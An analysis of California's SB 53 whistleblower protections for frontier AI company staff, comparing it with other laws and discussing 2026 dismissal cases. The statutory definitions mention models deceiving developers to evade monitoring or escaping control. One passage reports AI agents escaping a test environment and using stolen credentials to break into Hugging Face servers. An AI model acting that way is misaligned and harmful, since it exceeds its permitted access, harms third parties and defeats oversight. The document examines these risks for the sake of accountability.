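- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrably raises catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

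LawAI finds the resulting group hard to define. Because stealing weights can be an incident, a broad reading would include everyone who works on information security. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or even just the members who deal with catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide which reading applies.

Section 1102.5 already uses the "reasonable cause" standard, and SB 53 does not define it further. The employee needs facts that would lead a reasonable person to the same belief.

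The law does not define "specific and substantial danger" either. "Specific" presumably requires an identifiable problem, such as one model's test results, and rules out a general fear of AI. The danger must also result from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines closely. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must arise from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

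- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack that a person directs therefore falls outside the definition, however large, unless the model has also evaded control. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and a fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion. But the dangerous model need not itself exceed the computing threshold, as long as its maker is a frontier developer. In January 2026 LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one.

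SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger before it has hurt anyone. San Francisco Public Press concluded that the law generally protects people only after harm has occurred, but this confuses two definitions. The definition of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, determines which employees the law covers. A separate definition determines what those employees may report, and it includes dangers that have not yet caused harm. Wiener told the outlet that he thought protection applied before or after harm, and the text supports him for covered employees.

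SB 53 lets people use the internal anonymous channel in "good faith", which requires only an honest belief, even if the grounds are weak. The company must update the person monthly on its investigation and share reports and responses with its officers and directors quarterly, except any accused in the report. The ban on retaliation has a higher standard, reasonable cause. LawAI points out that someone can therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company discovers their identity and punishes them. The law does not expressly forbid companies from trying to find out who made a report.

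### How SB 53 works with Section 1102.5

Section 1102.5 lets any employee, whether an accountant or a safety researcher, report a reasonably suspected violation of law. SB 53 leaves that right in place, so employees can also report suspected breaches of the new duties it puts on developers. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and not mislead anyone about whether they do. All frontier developers must publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. They must also not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

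This closes part of the gap in Section 1102.5 without changing its wording. If a large frontier developer today skipped an approval required by its published framework, as Kokotajlo alleged happened with the release in India, it would break state law.

Where there is danger but no violation, only covered employees have protection. Other employees depend on the commitments in their company's framework. The company writes the framework itself, and vaguer commitments make a breach harder for employees to identify.

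### Three workers

A safety evaluator employed by a large frontier developer in California might, for example, run tests which suggest that a new model gives expert-level help with making a pathogen, beyond anything publicly available. She believes that hundreds of people could die, but the company has followed its framework and decides to release the model. She is almost certainly a covered employee, since assessing such risks is her job, and her test results give her reasonable cause. She may tell her manager, the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the company may not punish her for it, a protection that Section 1102.5 alone would not give her.

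A product engineer at the same company sees the same results and has the same fear, but he works on the app's interface and has no responsibility for safety, so he is probably not a covered employee. If he writes to the Attorney General only about the danger, neither SB 53 nor Section 1102.5 protects him. He would have protection if he had reasonable cause to believe that the company had violated its framework or misled the public about the results. He could also pass his concern to the evaluator, who could report it safely, but SB 53 would not protect him for telling her. Both SB 1047 and the first draft of SB 53 would have protected him for reporting the danger himself.

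The third person is an independent contractor who tests models for the company. She finds that its published safety report lists a model as passing a test it clearly failed. This may well violate SB 53, and an employee could report it. But she isn't an employee, so neither law stops the company from ending her contract. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat her as an employee. If she worked for an outside testing firm, Section 1102.5 might stop that firm from retaliating against her, but the developer could still end the firm's contract.

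The first draft of SB 53 would have protected the contractor most clearly, because it covered contractors and specifically allowed them to report false statements about critical risk to the Attorney General. Under SB 1047, she could have reported the false statement through the company's internal channel. She would have been protected in going to the Attorney General only if she had reason to think the statement also revealed an unreasonable risk or a breach of the bill's safety duties.

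### Proof, fees and the first official figures

If the company dismisses the evaluator and she sues under SB 53, she must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that her report was a contributing factor. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. The higher standard matters because a company can usually find some other reason for a dismissal. The same shift in the burden of proof already applied to employees who report violations under Section 1102.5.

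If a whistleblower wins her lawsuit, the court may choose to order the company to pay her reasonable attorney's fees. She can also ask for an injunction while the case continues. In deciding whether to grant one, the court must consider whether her treatment would frighten other covered employees into silence. LawAI puts the state's own penalty for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. SB 1047 would have used the same Labor Code penalty for retaliation.

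Starting on 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and combined information about whistleblower disclosures. These reports will cover only disclosures that covered employees made under SB 53 and that the Attorney General has reviewed. They will not include a product engineer who reports a violation under Section 1102.5, or an evaluator who tells only her manager. A low figure in 2027 could therefore mean that few employees saw a danger, that they were afraid to report it, or that they reported it in a way that the annual reports do not cover.

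## How far should protection go?

Several groups that had supported SB 53's early drafts were disappointed with the law Newsom signed. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a grassroots transparency group, complained to San Francisco Public Press that the protections now covered "only certain people" and certain kinds of threat. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, a nonprofit that represents technology whistleblowers, thought narrowing them threatened accountability in an industry with little regulation. The Public Press called the protection an illusion in its headline, but Encode defended the compromise.

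### Safety staff or everyone?

Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, told San Francisco Public Press that if too many people have protection, the number who "might take advantage of this in an unfair way" becomes very high. He said Encode wanted to protect the public but also took seriously the companies' wish to keep their trade secrets and not have whistleblowers drag them through disputes "in public or in private". Calvin does not appear to have commented publicly on the final limits, so this defence is Gandhi's alone. According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, Encode also said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, so the limits may have been among the concessions needed to get Newsom's signature.

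LawAI offers a better argument for the narrow version. The people responsible for assessing a risk are usually best placed to judge it, so their reports are likely to be better informed. That matters when the office receiving the reports has few AI specialists.

Gandhi's argument is weaker. No draft of SB 53 protected anyone who went to the press, so covering more staff would have produced more confidential reports, not more public scandals. Every employee in California could already report a suspected violation of law, and Gandhi cited no evidence that they abuse that right. LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law also covers contractors and reports of dangers to public health and safety. When New York passed its own frontier AI law in December 2025, it relied on that statute to protect whistleblowers. Developers with staff in New York are therefore already subject to protections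 about as broad as those Gandhi feared.

San Francisco Public Press also compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. The comparison is a little unfair to California because those industries have specialist regulators who can sort good reports from bad ones. "Illusion" is also too strong a word, because LawAI expects the law to cover most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way, and any employee may report a breach of SB 53.

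Omitting outside evaluators is harder to defend. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Abra Ganz, a policy researcher, and Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, argue that independent testing organisations are the best placed to oversee models because they do not share the company's conflicts of interest. Yet a developer can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop them from reporting a danger to a regulator, or even to the developer's own board. Gandhi's worry hardly applies to these organisations, because they are few and expert, and the developer has already chosen to trust them with its secrets.

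Companies and trade groups sent the legislature letters strongly objecting to the early whistleblower clauses, according to San Francisco Public Press. TechNet and its allies complained about a separate rule for one industry. A state could address that complaint by passing a general law like New York's, but such a law would protect more people at more companies. If the groups meant that Section 1102.5 was enough, they were asking California to leave the original gap open.

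### Catastrophes or lesser harms?

SB 53 is a law about catastrophic risk, and its threshold keeps the whistleblower clause consistent with that focus. Many lesser harms are already illegal, and any employee can report those. A broader clause might bury the few reports of mass danger under complaints about ordinary product faults.

But some serious harms fall below the threshold and break no clear law. Ben Gantt, a student at Harvard Law School, gives the example of an employee who learns that a model encourages emotional attachment and contributes to psychotic episodes in some users. This probably isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, though it is plainly a danger to public health. LawAI points out that, under a literal reading of the law, a risk of 49 deaths is too small to report. A model that might kill hundreds of people in separate accidents could also fall below the threshold, because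 the harm must come from a single incident. In New York, significant harm to one person can be enough.

SB 53's harm threshold is awkward to apply, as a real incident shows. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. The agents were looking for information for a task, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, ask what would have happened to an employee who had foreseen the escape and warned the government. Evading the developer's control and carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack are both on SB 53's list of dangerous conduct. But the employee would also have needed reason to believe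 that the possible harm met the law's threshold. They could have argued that agents able to break into one company might do far worse elsewhere. It is hard to predict whether a court would agree, and the employee would have had to decide whether to report without knowing.

The law also excludes risks from lawful federal activity. Legislators added this exception in September 2025, two months after the Defense Department announced AI partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that lawful government activity can be deadly, as the atomic tests in Nevada were. An engineer who thinks a military system is unsafe may therefore have no protection under the danger clause, even if many lives are at stake. A state might understandably avoid encouraging reports about federal defence work, but protecting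 reports to a federal authority would have been much less problematic.

### Reasonable cause or good faith?

Lawrence Lessig, who represented the right to warn signatories, would have preferred the good-faith standard, which SB 53 uses only for the internal anonymous channel. He worries that uncertainty about what the law protects will keep people silent, and thinks a technical worker can apply a test of honest belief without having to act as a lawyer or risk analyst.

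Rosenberg put the complaint more strongly, saying that a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" to prove that a risk would cause enough damage to qualify. This exaggerates the law's requirement of reasonable cause, which falls well short of proof. LawAI considers the standard friendly to whistleblowers.

Existing whistleblower laws vary, though Luskin describes the requirement as a departure from the standard. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025), a response to the governor's working group, lists several. Federal employees must "reasonably believe" that they are disclosing a danger, while railway workers and employees in Illinois need only good faith. SB 53's standard of belief is therefore fairly ordinary, but its casualty threshold is unusual.

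A good-faith standard also has drawbacks. A company would have to tolerate sincere but baseless reports, and it would have a reason to attack the employee's sincerity, for example by pointing to a missed promotion. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) warn that employers often use mixed motives to defeat valid claims. They recommend protecting employees regardless of motive if their belief is reasonable, judged by what someone with similar expertise would think in the same circumstances. In *Some Thoughts on SB 53* (2025), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) had asked for more protection. It wanted the bill to cover good-faith reports even if the risk later turned out to fall below the threshold.

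Lowering the threshold would solve much of Lessig's problem without changing the standard of belief. An evaluator may have strong grounds to think a model helps people make a pathogen, but little basis for estimating whether an attack would hurt 40 people or 60. Under a "substantial and specific danger" test like New York's, the evaluator would not need to make that estimate.

### Officials or the public?

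The main argument for keeping reports confidential is that it protects trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold warn that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to competitors without consequences. Confidentiality also helps security. An engineer could make the danger worse by publishing details of how a model helps with a weapon or how someone might steal its weights, but an official can receive the same details without spreading them.

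The "Right to Warn" signatories still wanted to be able to go public if other ways of raising a concern failed, and in California those other ways are weak. LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change course. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks either. An engineer could follow SB 53 exactly and keep their job, and the company could still release the model.

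Insiders don't seem to expect much help from officials. Ganz and Koch's article on SB 53 cites a survey of frontier lab staff by AIWI, a whistleblower charity, in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. People who answer such a survey may be more sceptical than their colleagues, but a unanimous result is still a bad sign. The Attorney General's office has said it is hiring an AI expert. Bullock and Arnold cite the Securities and Exchange Commission as an example of a capable agency that attracts whistleblowers. It has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 of them since 2012.

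In its comments on the early draft of SB 53, AIWI called protection for going public "critical" in cases such as urgent danger, poor handling of an earlier report, or fear that someone would destroy evidence. It cited the European Union's whistleblower directive as a precedent. By July 2026 Koch had changed his advice. His guide with Ganz still describes such protection as international best practice in cases of grave danger, but does not recommend it for American laws because it would be unprecedented there. This is a judgement about what legislators will accept, and it does not answer the argument for protecting public disclosure as a last resort.

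Some proposals fall between strict secrecy and a general right to publish. Ganz and Koch would let employees report to members of Congress, who can hold hearings and put pressure on a company even without a regulator. Labenz proposes letting testers describe a model's behaviour but not the techniques behind it, which would answer much of the trade-secret objection. This would help less with security, because criminals can use a public description of a dangerous ability to choose which model to try.

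### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a matching bill in the House. Obernolte had also led that year's attempt to override state AI laws, so he evidently wanted whistleblower protection even though he wanted less state regulation.

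| | SB 53 | Federal bill | Ganz and Koch's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Frontier developers' employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors, including those outside AI labs | All workers involved in AI development, ideally with outside evaluators, board members and people who help a whistleblower |
| What | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, a breach of federal law, or a security flaw that could let someone steal a model | Dangers to public safety, health or national security, and breaches of state or federal law |
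| How sure | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief, whatever the motive |
| To whom | The Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues | Appropriate government officials, or people inside the company | Government agencies, members of Congress, and people inside the company |

The federal bill is much broader than SB 53 on the first two questions and similar on the last two. It would also protect an engineer in Texas, whom California's labour code does not cover. Employers could not use contracts to make staff waive their rights under the bill, or force them to take retaliation claims to private arbitration. Luskin notes that SB 53 still permits arbitration agreements.

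Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial industry opposition to the federal bill in June 2025. This is only weak evidence that companies found the bill acceptable, and therefore that SB 53 didn't need to be so narrow, because companies have little reason to fight a bill that may never reach a vote.

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of becoming law. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contained whistleblower protections. All three were still proposals in August, and by early December 2026 there was no sign that Congress had enacted any of them.

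### The 2026 cases

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, that the announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead to corner-cutting. Pearl (2026), in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, observed that Coxon had revealed no secrets. Evan Hubinger, a leader in Anthropic's alignment division, publicly agreed with him about the danger.

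News outlets called Coxon a whistleblower, but SB 53 had little to do with his case. He resigned, and there is no report that Anthropic retaliated. If it had, he would still have faced several obstacles:

- He addressed the public instead of an official or a manager.
- He warned about the whole industry, not a specific danger from one model.
- He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. This probably did not make him a covered employee.
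- Anthropic may not have been a frontier developer. LawAI did not count it as one in January, so the answer would depend on how much computing power it had used since then.

The federal bill would not have covered his posts either. Coxon could speak freely mainly because he was willing to give up his job and equity. SB 53 would have mattered more if he had stayed and reported a specific breach of a safety framework that the law required Anthropic to follow.

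In early January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led its product policy team. She had told colleagues she opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Futurism, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee. Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false". The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

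Here OpenAI was clearly a frontier developer, and Beiermeister's team wrote safeguards, so she might have been a covered employee. The main difficulty is that she objected to sexual content, which is not one of SB 53's routes to catastrophe, although she had also raised concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. She would probably need to show that she had reported a suspected violation of law to someone with authority over her, which Section 1102.5 protects whatever the employee's job. The dates also matter, because SB 53 took effect only on 1 January 2026. Under the federal bill, she could instead argue that the company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public health.

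Sayidali and colleagues say almost no one can prove a dismissal like this was retaliation. Proving it is easier in California than that suggests because the state shifts the burden of proof, but this helps only workers whose reports were protected to begin with.

The closest test of SB 53 came in October, when OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. According to Chan, Korbak said the company had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was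 his job.

Safety researchers at OpenAI are probably covered employees if they work in California. But the evaluator METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI's management, so SB 53 would not protect a report to it. Even Ganz and Koch's guide treats evaluators as people who need protection rather than people an employee can safely report to.

The three researchers' public letter does not help them either, because they posted it after OpenAI fired them. Their strongest claim would rest on what they had told managers beforehand. In the letter, they urged OpenAI to keep its promises to let outside monitors into the company and preserve the ability to monitor its models. If those promises were in OpenAI's published framework, and the researchers had warned a manager that the company was breaking them, SB 53 would have protected the warning. A court would then have to decide whether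 the warning contributed to the firings and whether OpenAI would have fired the researchers over the sensitive information anyway.

In another dispute, a former xAI engineer sued the company in California in June 2026, alleging that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks of its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. LawAI counts xAI as a frontier developer, so the suit could test SB 53's whistleblower protections if the engineer relies on them and his work made him a covered employee. As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known case of a worker winning protection under SB 53 or of anyone enforcing its whistleblower provisions.
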